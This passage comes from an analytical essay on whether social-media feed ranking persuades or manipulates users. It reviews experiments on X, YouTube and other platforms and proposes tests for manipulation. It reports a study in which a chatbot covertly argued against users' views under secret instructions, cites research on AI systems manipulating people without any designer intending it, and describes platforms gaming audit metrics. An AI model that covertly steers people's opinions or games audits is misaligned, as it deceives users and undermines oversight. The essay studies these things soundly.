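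The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the shift in attitudes. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, so the 3.7-point difference in following conservative accounts amounts to roughly ten people. Nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off again, which would have been the most direct test. The researchers also didn't vary whom people followed, so they can't show that the new accounts caused the change in attitudes.

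The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the two starting groups. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

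If the explanation is right, the null result on Facebook and Instagram doesn't show whether ranking had an effect there. Showing an effect would require switching ranking on for people who had not been using it.

The explanation also complicates the question of autonomy, because the lasting part of the influence depends on a choice the user makes. She decides to follow an activist and can unfollow them at any time. But she makes that decision after the feed has shown her more activists and fewer news reports than she would otherwise have seen, and she may not know this.

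Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the effects come from amplifying engaging content rather than direct ideological persuasion. He therefore warns against expecting a conservative shift in every country, since engaging posts elsewhere might lean the other way. This seems right, and it means the ranking could have shifted people's views without anyone at X intending it.

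### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change, keeping X's ranked feed but using a browser extension to move certain political posts up or down for ten days. These posts expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party.

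Moving these posts down reduced affective polarisation by about 2.1 degrees on the thermometer. Affective polarisation can therefore change over short periods, even though switching X's whole ranking on or off didn't affect it. The results may differ because Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party, while a chronological feed still contains plenty of them.

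Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, using a browser extension to alter feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, around a US presidential election. Each of the 9,386 participants was given one of five alternative rankings or, in the control group, kept the platforms' own rankings. The control group's posts passed through the same server with the same delay, so people couldn't identify an altered feed by its speed.

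The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Asterisks mark those significant at the 5 per cent level. The user-experience index combines questions about whether people had recently learned something useful on a platform, made a meaningful connection, had a bad experience or seen something they considered bad for the world.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation | User experience |
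|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of either party | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
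| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The overall reduction in polarisation is very small, amounting on the thermometer to about 1.5 degrees off an average gap of 40. Stray and colleagues note that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. However, the thermometer result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the polarisation index was one of ten primary outcomes, which raises the risk of a chance finding. It is somewhat reassuring that all five estimates are in the same direction and that Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size.

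The effect might also be small because the extension worked only in a desktop browser, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined. Over half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, so most of what they saw was probably unaltered. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X at the start, the estimate fell to −0.015 and was no longer significant. That might mean the effect came mainly from X, or just that the remaining sample was too small.

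Platforms wouldn't necessarily lose users by making such changes. The altered rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. The decline in user experience came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which raises the question of whether anyone should make people's feeds less pleasant for the sake of social harmony.

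### More partisan recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and used recommendations collected from YouTube. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total.

In three of the experiments, people watched a first video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The comparison group got two from each side. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched an assigned sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level of extremity.

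Making recommendations more slanted changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The first video did affect the attitudes of people with moderate views, so the survey questions were able to detect some change.

This is good evidence against the claim that a single session of one-sided recommendations radicalises large numbers of people. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of months of use, because the sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues also say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups. But they cite a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which steering recommendations towards balanced news led people to watch more of it but didn't detectably change their attitudes.

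### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

None of these experiments tested a secret attempt to move people towards a particular opinion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) did, but it used a chatbot rather than a feed, so its results don't measure how much a feed's ranking can persuade people.

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid people to use it for four weeks, to get them used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

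Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert version had few chances to work, because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations and 40 per cent of the people in that group never saw a mention. But the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.07 standard deviations, so low exposure doesn't fully explain the weak result. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

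Some participants noticed the influence. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

A feed might influence attitudes more or less effectively than a chatbot. A ranker can show Ruth a post about trams whenever she opens the app, while a chatbot has to wait for her to raise a suitable subject. The ranker can also influence her by leaving posts out, which she is less likely to notice than an odd remark from a chatbot. But it depends on what other people have written, and it can't reply to her objections.

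In the experiment, the effect was ten times larger when the researchers made sure that people had a conversation about the subject. Search experiments that give people nothing else to read may likewise produce much larger effects than ordinary use would.

### A change of attitude is not a loss of autonomy

Even a large and certain shift in attitudes wouldn't show that a feed had manipulated anyone. Someone who came to see immigration as more important after switching to X's ranked feed might have read accurate reports she would otherwise have missed, or she might have mistaken a lopsided selection for a fair one, as Ruth could with the tram reports. She would give the same survey answer in both cases. The ranked feed's shortage of news reports is grounds for suspicion, but we can't infer from it how well she reasoned from what she saw.

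The same applies when the change seems welcome. As with the quiet demotion in Ruth's feed, seeing fewer insults may give someone a truer picture of the other party or too rosy a one. Stray and colleagues asked people to tell true headlines from false ones, which comes closer to measuring how they respond to reasons. None of the five rankings, including the one that added news, made a significant difference to how well people did this, so the test provides no evidence that they became less polarised because they were better informed.

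Attitude surveys also do not measure some ways a feed could reduce autonomy. In Graff's example, Alice gives up her French for a concert, and her political opinions play no part. A feed that regularly drew people away from their plans could leave every measure of polarisation unchanged. An experiment that finds no effect on attitudes therefore does not rule out that autoplay, or adverts timed to people's moods, could reduce autonomy.

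Averages can also hide differences between people. The reduction of 0.027 standard deviations could mean that everybody changed by that amount, or that one person in 37 changed by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. An average of zero could come from equal numbers of people moving in opposite directions. Researchers can look for these differences by comparing subgroups, but this takes large samples, and Gauthier and colleagues say that theirs was too small to do it reliably.

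Finally, the surveys don't show whether people endorsed the change in their views. Gauthier and colleagues asked about political views, use of X and life satisfaction, but not whether participants were content with how their views had developed. Stray and colleagues asked about good and bad experiences on the platforms. Velez and colleagues came closest to asking about the influence itself, with questions about whether the chatbot seemed biased or persuasive. But someone can notice an attempt to persuade her and still be glad of the argument, so these answers don't show whether she endorsed its effect.

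### How long the effects last, and who took part

We know little about how long any of these changes last. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks, while they were still meant to be on their assigned feeds. Stray and colleagues took their final survey in January 2025, when the altered rankings were still on after three to four months. That duration suggests the effect wasn't just a reaction to something new, but it doesn't show whether the effect would last without the extension.

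Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the initial effect was so small. In a side experiment, they had the chatbot make the case for social media to people they paid to discuss the subject. The effect of this conversation fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks, so some persuasion outlasts the conversation.

Participants don't always do what researchers ask. In the X experiment, 85 per cent said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who ran the extension, it recorded 89 per cent on their assigned feed. These lapses usually make an effect look smaller, because some people in each group are using the other group's feed. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out, but this doesn't seem to explain the results.

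Dropout was a bigger problem for Stray and colleagues, and only 3,739 people answered their final survey. Dropout rates were almost identical in the altered-feed and control groups, so the comparison between them is probably fair. But the researchers had to contact more than 250,000 people to find their participants. Participants had to use Chrome on a computer and install software that could alter what they saw. People who scroll mainly on their phones, or who would never install such software, might react differently.

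Working with a platform avoids some of these problems, since a company can change feeds on phones and record exactly what everyone sees. But the company has to agree to the experiment, and critics may doubt how independent the results are. Gauthier and colleagues did not depend on a company's cooperation, but they had to use a smaller sample and rely mostly on participants' own reports of their feed settings. In either case, a platform can change its ranking during a study without telling the researchers.

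Even a perfect experiment on individuals couldn't measure what happens when everyone's feed changes at once. If X demoted insults for all its users, politicians might write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues expect such responses to make the effects larger, but they couldn't test this with their design.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) tries to estimate collective effects with a simulation based on Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. In the simulation, a chronological feed spread people's attention over more politicians and news outlets and made the audiences of those accounts overlap more. Surveys of individuals, like those on Facebook and Instagram, couldn't have detected this. But the simulation assumes that people never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, so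 it leaves out the new attachments that, according to Gauthier and colleagues, make a ranked feed's influence last.

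## How to test whether a feed manipulates or persuades

Field experiments can show that a feed changed people's attitudes, but not whether it persuaded or manipulated them. To tell the difference, an auditor needs to measure something more specific than "manipulation". *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper is concerned with AI systems that manipulate people without any designer intending it.

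### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Engineers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows what the system decides, what its decisions affect and what earns it a reward. If one arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's mood, and another from her mood to rewarded clicks, the system has an incentive to influence her mood. Drawing the diagram requires knowledge of the whole training process, which outsiders rarely have. A system with an incentive also may not act on it, because the system may have too little data or people may be too hard to change.

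Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent as a condition, without implying that software has a mind. A system has intent in their sense if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One way to check is to change the situation so that the behaviour no longer serves the objective, and see whether the system stops. Without a condition like this, a system that showed Ruth a diet advert on a bad evening while trying out adverts at random might count as manipulating her.

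Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommend checking separately whether she knows that the attempt is happening, how it works and how it affects her decisions. With the diet advert, Ruth knows about the attempt but not the timing. Researchers can ask people what they noticed, although some will agree with whatever the question suggests. In the experiment in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, people saw similarly biased content on three platforms, and only 5.48 per cent showed any awareness of the bias.

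Harm is the hardest of the four to measure. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this to a feed means deciding what she would have seen instead and what counts as being better off, and people with different values will disagree about both.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, a person who knows about an influence and doesn't assent to it is being coerced. But autoplay doesn't seem to coerce Ruth, who can see it and stop it, so an auditor shouldn't rely on covertness alone. Each of the five tests below checks for a different sign of manipulation.

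### Telling people how the influence works

In a disclosure test, an auditor explains an influence to a randomly chosen group of users and compares their behaviour with that of other users. If the influence has less effect on the informed users, it probably depended on people not knowing about it.

Many effects don't shrink much when people are warned about them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 432 to 669 people each. Participants rated political adverts, some of which matched their personality, and half of the matched adverts came with a warning about targeting. On a five-point scale, people rated matched adverts 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others. The warning lowered this difference by 0.03 to 0.06 points, which Carrella and colleagues consider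 practically zero.

Their standard was rather generous, because it treated any change under 0.126 points as negligible when the whole advantage of targeting was not much larger. In the third experiment, the warning removed over a third of that advantage. The ratings also measure how persuasive people found the adverts, not whether the adverts changed their minds.

Research on nudges has had similar results. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications and found no sign that disclosure makes nudges less effective. But the results may not apply to feeds, because 88 per cent of the effects came from defaults, such as a pre-ticked box, and only two studies took place outside a laboratory or online survey.

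People may also fail to take in the disclosure. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reports that in several studies, only about half of participants, or fewer, could answer simple questions about it. The message itself can also influence people, and in one study it had a larger effect than the default it disclosed. A good test therefore checks that people understood the message and gives the comparison group a different message of similar length. Disclosure does sometimes weaken a nudge. In one experiment Michaelsen cites, it reduced the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus from 62 to 50 per cent.

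The disclosure test misses the manipulation in autoplay, because Ruth already understands the countdown and it still keeps her up. The test can also wrongly classify a good book recommendation as manipulative if someone rejects the book only because she dislikes being profiled.

### Asking people later

Brown connects manipulation with behaviour that people cannot reflectively endorse, and an endorsement test asks people whether they endorse theirs. The auditor waits until any passing mood is over, explains what the system did, and asks whether the person still accepts the result. It helps to have a record of what the person wanted beforehand. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of any change.

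If people reject choices made under the influence much more often than similar choices made without it, the influence probably worked against their own standards. The comparison is necessary because people also regret purchases that nobody manipulated them into making. For example, someone might regret buying a concert ticket because the band played badly.

The test can also miss a serious loss of autonomy, since the woman whose feed narrowed her interests to dieting would say she accepts the result.

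### Changing the reasons but not the timing

A reason-swapping test keeps an item's position or timing the same but makes the reasons in it better or worse. For example, an auditor could replace a well-argued article about trams with a weak one in the same position. If readers are just as convinced, the quality of the argument wasn't what convinced them. The auditor needs control over what people see, and should use weak but accurate material to avoid deceiving them.

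Search experiments like Epstein and Li's do only half of this, because they change the order of the pages but not their quality. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports a similar experiment with 208 people, in which the favoured candidate's average rating hardly changed (7.10 to 6.90), while the rival's fell from 7.07 to 4.42. People apparently took in the top pages' criticisms of the rival. We would need to replace strong criticisms with weak ones to know whether people also judged those criticisms well.

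One-sided stories can pass this test and still mislead, because Ruth may weigh each report well without realising what the feed has left out. Someone who can't judge medical studies may find a bad one as convincing as a good one, even though nobody is manipulating her.

### Finding out why the system chose the item

The explanation test is whether the system chose an item because of this effect on people like the user. Pepp and colleagues add this condition to accounts of manipulation without intent. The best evidence would come from retraining the system on data in which the effect no longer earns a reward and checking whether it still chooses the item. Usually only the platform can do this.

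A difference in what people see isn't enough to show that a feed manipulates them. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* (2025), a Reuters story, describes an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5 per cent of the content they saw was "eating disorder adjacent", such as posts that judged people's body types. The figure for the others was 3.3 per cent. Meta's researchers said they couldn't establish what caused the difference, because unhappy teenagers might have been looking for such posts. The study therefore can't replace an explanation test, though it is a good reason to run one.

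A positive result doesn't prove manipulation either, since a system may recommend a French lesson because people who want to learn French click on it.

### Comparing one feed with another

An auditor can also compare randomly assigned feeds, as the field experiments did. If the results differ, the choice of feed had an effect, but good recommendations can cause a difference too, so this doesn't prove manipulation. The test can also miss manipulation that both feeds share. If both have autoplay, for example, comparing them won't show that it keeps people awake.

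The result of a test depends on what the feed is compared with. Carroll and colleagues mention random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's system and no platform at all as possible comparisons. For a study of an advert's timing, the most informative comparison is probably the same feed with the advert shown at a random time, since everything else stays the same.

A user can run a rough version of this test herself. Each evening, she could toss a coin to choose between the ranked and chronological feeds and write down how long she means to stay, then check the next day whether she kept to it. After a month or two, she would have some evidence about her own habits, though not about why the system ranks posts as it does.

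### The diet advert with invented numbers

Suppose a platform divides 40,000 users at random into four equal groups and shows everyone the same accurate advert for a diet plan. Two groups see it on an evening when the system detects that their mood is low, and the other two see it on an ordinary evening. In each pair, one group reads an explanation of why the advert appeared that evening, while the other reads an unrelated message of the same length. A month later, the platform tells all buyers how it timed the advert and asks whether they regret buying the plan.

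All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Evening | Explained the timing | People shown the advert | Buyers | Purchase rate | Buyers with regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 50 |
| Low mood | No | 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 350 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 50 |
| Low mood | Yes | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 90 |

Showing the advert on a low evening raises the purchase rate by 4 percentage points (6 − 2) without an explanation, but by only 1 point (3 − 2) with one. Because the platform assigned the evenings at random, we can conclude that the timing caused extra purchases and that the explanation removed three-quarters of the effect.

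We can't yet conclude that the explanation helped people see past their mood. They may have been annoyed that the platform was tracking it. To check this, the platform could tell another group that it tracks moods but chose the time of their advert at random. If that group also bought much less, annoyance would be the more likely cause.

Without an explanation of the timing, people made 400 more purchases on low evenings than on ordinary ones, and the number they regretted was 300 higher. Informed buyers therefore rejected most of the extra purchases, but not the remaining 100. Explaining the timing on low evenings prevented 260 purchases that people would have regretted and 40 that they would have been happy with.

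Now suppose the platform repeats the undisclosed part of the experiment but doubles the price of the plan. The number of buyers falls from 200 to 80 on ordinary evenings, but only from 600 to 540 on low evenings. A higher price is a good reason not to buy, and people respond to it much less when their mood is low.

None of this shows why the system normally shows the advert when it does, since the experiment set which evenings it appeared on. Suppose that people are in a low mood on 30 per cent of evenings, but that 70 per cent of the diet adverts appear on those evenings in normal use. If engineers then retrained the system on data in which mood no longer predicts purchases, and the share dropped to about 30 per cent, that would be strong evidence that the system was showing the adverts on low evenings because people buy more then.

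Together, these results would justify calling the timing manipulative on most accounts of manipulation, although someone who thinks manipulation requires intention would also need evidence about what the staff intended. We still couldn't tell which of the 600 buyers the platform had manipulated, since about 200 would probably have bought the plan on an ordinary evening.

### Barrier-to-Exit on Amazon

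Researchers outside a platform rarely have data like these. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used public book ratings to ask whether Amazon's recommendations had made it harder for people to change their tastes. The measure, Barrier-to-Exit, estimates how much effort a user must make to show a recommender system that her preferences have changed, and comes from Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury.

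The calculation starts with a score for each user's interest in a category, such as thrillers, during a given period:

Interest = sum of (the book's relevance to the category × the user's rating)

For example, a thriller with a relevance of 1 and a rating of 5 adds 5 points, and a horror novel with a relevance of 0.5 and a rating of 4 adds 2. The user's normal range is within two standard deviations of her recent average. If her interest rises above this range and later falls below it, she has changed her preference. Her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the interest scores in between, so it is higher if she gives many relevant ratings as her interest falls.

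The data contained about 51 million ratings by 15 million users from 1998 to 2018. Only about 51,000 users had given enough ratings and changed their preferences in the required way. Among them, after Rystrøm allowed for how many ratings each person gave, Barrier-to-Exit grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over twenty years (1.018²⁰ ≈ 1.43).

Ratings are a weak proxy for what the system responds to. Amazon's recommendations probably depend mainly on what people browse and buy, and the data include neither. People also rate books partly to advise other customers. Someone who has lost interest in thrillers may just stop buying them instead of rating them low, so the ratings wouldn't show the change.

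Another problem is that the sample consists of unusually active reviewers who did manage to change, so it excludes anyone whose tastes the system had fixed completely. There were also few observations from the early years. And because the data don't include the recommendations, the trend could come from changes in the books on sale or in how people review them. The study gives some reason to investigate Amazon, but Rystrøm acknowledges that it provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

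### Newer audits with simulated users

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating accounts and controlling how those accounts behave. *When "For You" Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied how well TikTok users can remove a topic from their feeds. The researchers trained accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then cloned each account by sending TikTok a copy of its viewing history, so that accounts with the same history could behave differently.

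In an initial test, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the videos shown to clones that kept watching the topic and 16 per cent for clones that skipped every video. For clones that marked cooking videos "Not Interested", the share was 4.75 per cent, about the same as for an account with no history. The button works, but users have to open the share menu or hold down on a video to find it.

The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each topic and had some accounts start watching the topic again. These accounts got significantly more of it than accounts that kept rejecting it in 11 of the 15 runs where they had rejected it by skipping, and in 5 of the 15 where they had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. A relapse isn't strong evidence of manipulation, because even a feed that followed its users' wishes perfectly would show more cooking to someone who had started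 watching it again. But it matters for a user with conflicting wishes, who may have pressed the button to protect herself from her later impulses.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used 68 simulated accounts to see how recommendations change over one to two weeks. TikTok moved accounts interested in climate change or vaccines towards neutral videos, but it strongly reinforced an interest in US politics. It generally recommended videos that agreed with the account's views, though on US politics the feed drifted towards left-leaning videos, which Pecher and colleagues think current events may explain.

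*Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard toolkit for testing whether recommender systems respond to explicit instructions, and such tools make platforms easier to compare. Tests with simulated users can show what a feed offers and how well its controls work, but not whether it persuades or manipulates anyone, because simulated users have no tastes to change or plans to abandon.

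Platforms might also learn to pass an audit without improving. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that can replace harmful items with variants that do the same harm but get a better audit score. The paper proposes publishing which items count as equivalent and giving them all the same cautious score. A platform could cheat on a disclosure test more simply, by writing explanations that users don't read.

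### Results that justify the word "manipulation"

The table applies the five tests to the six things Ruth's feed might do. The entries are predictions, since nobody has run the tests on these cases.

| Case | Does the effect survive disclosure? | Do informed users accept it later? | Does it persist with worse reasons? | Did the platform or system choose it for this effect? | Does a comparison feed give a different result? |
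|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing article | Yes | Probably | No | Not if it chose the article for its quality | Yes, if the other feed leaves it out |
| One-sided stories | Not once she knows what is missing | Probably not | No | Yes, if staff want to win support for the tram | Yes, if the other feed is balanced |
| Diet advert | Mostly not | Mostly not | Mostly | Yes, if retraining changes the timing | Yes, if the other feed times it at random |
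| Autoplay | Yes | Not if she still thinks she should have slept | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the other feed stops after each video |
| Friends' approval | Yes, if she already sees the full picture | Depends on the user | Probably | Depends on why it displays the badges | Probably, if the other feed hides them |
| Quiet demotion | Unclear | Probably, in many cases | Unclear | Yes | Slightly |

No single column separates manipulation from persuasion. To call an arrangement manipulative, an auditor should first show that it changes what people do and that the platform or its system uses it because of that effect. She also needs evidence that it works by making people respond less well to their reasons or act against their own judgement.

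We would have evidence that the diet advert manipulates people if its effect mostly disappeared after disclosure, persisted when the plan became a worse buy, and led to purchases that people later rejected. The one-sided stories would pass the reason-swapping test, so the case for calling them manipulative depends on whether Ruth changes her mind when she learns what the feed left out. Autoplay's effect would survive disclosure, but calling it manipulative would still be justified if it kept people watching duller videos and they consistently said afterwards that they had meant to stop.

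An effect is probably persuasion if it persists after a disclosure that people understood, weakens when the reasons get worse, and leaves them content with the result. This is true even if the platform shows the item only to increase engagement, unless we accept an account like Gorin's, on which the platform's attitude is enough to make the influence manipulative.

Other combinations of evidence justify only concern. Widespread regret, without evidence of why the system chose the items, may show that a feed is harming people, but not that it is manipulating them. An effect that disappears on disclosure doesn't show manipulation either if nobody has checked whether the message annoyed people. Meta's figures on teenagers justify more concern than the Amazon trend because they describe what vulnerable people saw. Meta could follow them up by changing what its system learns from these teenagers'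 behaviour and measuring whether the difference remains.

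## Whether ranking for good ends, or with user control, respects autonomy

Suppose a test shows that a feed changes how people feel without giving them any reason to feel differently. The platform's staff might answer that they meant well, for example that they moved insults down the feed so users would hate each other less. They might add that every feed needs some order, so choosing a good one can hardly be manipulation. Or they might let users choose the order themselves.

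### Some order is unavoidable

The first defence comes from the debate about nudges, a term that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of nudges argue that there is often no neutral way to present a choice. A doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate for an operation still has to put one first. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. These defenders say that if some influence is unavoidable, choosing a helpful one isn't manipulative.

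The argument applies well to feeds, because something has to appear at the top of Ruth's feed. Even a chronological feed places an insult posted a minute ago above a careful article posted hours earlier. So a ranking is not objectionable merely because it affects what Ruth sees.

The encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones would probably have bumped into him by accident anyway, but that doesn't excuse pushing him off the train. Similarly, the fact that accidental influences are everywhere doesn't by itself justify using such influences on purpose.

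This defeats the simplest version of the defence, but a platform's position differs from Jones's. Jones could have stood still and left the jostling to the crowd. A platform's staff have to write some ranking rule, and once they know how each rule affects readers, even keeping the chronological feed is a decision with foreseen effects. A closer comparison would be a Jones who has to fall against somebody when the train brakes and turns away from a frail old man towards a sturdy student. Few people would blame him, even though he acts deliberately.

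The reply therefore doesn't count against choosing the least harmful order, but it does mean that a platform must defend its choice by its purpose and method, not just by saying that it had to choose something. Much of what a feed does is also avoidable. It can put items in order without timing adverts to low moods, counting down to the next video or keeping the ranking rule secret.

### Feeds that quietly reduce hostility or add news

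Among the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, the one that demoted insults and moral outrage and the one that added news are good cases to try this on.

A good purpose isn't enough to justify them. If manipulation were wrong only when it harmed its target, well-meant manipulation could never be wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers, if any, defend that view. The purpose also may not be the user's own good. Everyone may benefit from a calmer electorate, but the people who got extra news enjoyed their feeds slightly less. It may be reasonable to ask that of them for other people's benefit, as it is to ask drivers to slow down near a school.

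The best argument for calling quiet demotion manipulative is that the platform tries to make Ruth feel warmer towards the party she opposes without giving her a reason to. Her feelings change because of posts she doesn't see, and she can't allow for this because she doesn't know about it. The one-sided stories about trams worked in much the same way. Most people would call it manipulation if a platform used the same technique to hide only the insults that came from one party's supporters.

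Anger is also sometimes the right response. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that rewarding "bridging" posts, which build understanding between opposing groups, can conflict with dissent and protest. A filter for moral outrage may treat a tenant's angry post about a landlord who left her without heating much like a bully's post.

The best case against starts from the feed that the new ranking replaces. As the Twitter audit suggested, ranking by engagement can show people more political anger than they want, so demoting insults may correct a false picture of the other side. It doesn't exploit any weakness of Ruth's, and she can still find the posts. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, describes moving a post 100 places down, where a user who keeps scrolling will reach it. (For someone who reads thirty posts and closes the app, of course,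 this is the same as removing it.)

The case against seems stronger when the system judges posts by their own qualities and applies one rule to everybody, as a newspaper editor does in keeping name-calling off the letters page. It is much weaker when the system judges posts by their effect on the reader. Suppose the system learned which posts made Ruth in particular feel warmer towards her opponents, and showed her those whether or not they were typical. It would then be targeting her feelings much as the diet advert did, though for a better purpose.

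Adding news is closer to persuasion, because news gives people reasons, but choosing which information to show people can still steer them. The encyclopedia's example is a nutrition label, which might lead shoppers to choose food for health instead of taste. Stray and colleagues used outside experts' ratings to choose their news sources, which reduces the risk of partisan bias. But a user who came to see photos of her nieces might still object that someone else had decided what she should think about.

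### Disclosure and consent

A platform could answer the complaint about secrecy by telling people what it does. This probably wouldn't make its ranking much less effective, since research on nudges has found no sign that disclosure weakens them. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* also predicts that people will lose trust in a bridging system that seems opaque or illegitimate. The main drawback of openness is that people can more easily exploit a rule they know. For example, if a platform rewards curiosity and compassion, some users will post sarcastic questions that look curious.

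A platform can tell Ruth about a ranking without getting her consent. She may read that the platform demotes insults, dislike the policy, and stay because her friends are there. Her consent means little unless she can refuse the ranking without leaving the site, perhaps by switching back to the old one.

Consent doesn't require a user to know about each influence as it happens. The encyclopedia mentions plays that work on the audience's emotions and games in which players mislead each other, neither of which seems wrong. Theatregoers don't know when the sad scene is coming, but they know what kind of experience they have chosen. A user who turned on a setting called "calmer politics" would likewise know what kind of influence she had chosen, even if she didn't notice each instance of it.

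It is harder to tell whether experiments respect autonomy, because researchers often need participants not to know which group they are in. Participants in the experiment by Stray and colleagues installed the extension themselves, but the researchers took care to hide who had an altered feed. People can still consent without knowing their group, as patients in a drug trial do when they agree to take either the drug or a placebo. A volunteer for a feed experiment can do the same if she knows what the possible feeds are like and what the risks are, can leave at any time, and learns afterwards which feed she had.

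Hiding a study's aim from participants is more serious than hiding which group they are in. Someone might agree to "changes in your feed" but object to changes meant to alter her feelings about a political party. Researchers have a good reason to be vague, since participants who know the aim may give the answers they think the researchers want. Researchers could instead describe several possible aims without saying which applied, and let participants withdraw their data at the end.

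Facebook's 2012 experiment on moods had a much weaker claim to consent, because the company relied on its general terms of use instead of asking the people involved. Even full consent from every volunteer in an experiment doesn't entitle a platform to make the same change for everyone else.

### Brown's case for control and explanation

If consent matters, the obvious next step is to let people shape their own feeds. Brown argues for this partly on the grounds that clicks and viewing time are poor guides to what people want, so platforms would do better to ask them.

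They could do this with short surveys, for example by asking whether people want more varied posts. Brown also discusses "middleware", which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama has defended. Middleware would let users replace a platform's ranking with an outside one, perhaps from a group of universities that vouches for the reliability of sources. More ambitious proposals include a recommender that users can talk to, and a personal assistant that finds posts for them so that they never have to open the site.

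Control alone wouldn't have helped Farah, who thought her conservative feed reflected her own behaviour when it may have reflected her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants explanations of what makes users "similar" to one another. "People like you watched this" is useless to Farah unless she knows whether "like you" means people who behave like her or people who live near her. Brown admits that engineers still can't explain the most complex systems well.

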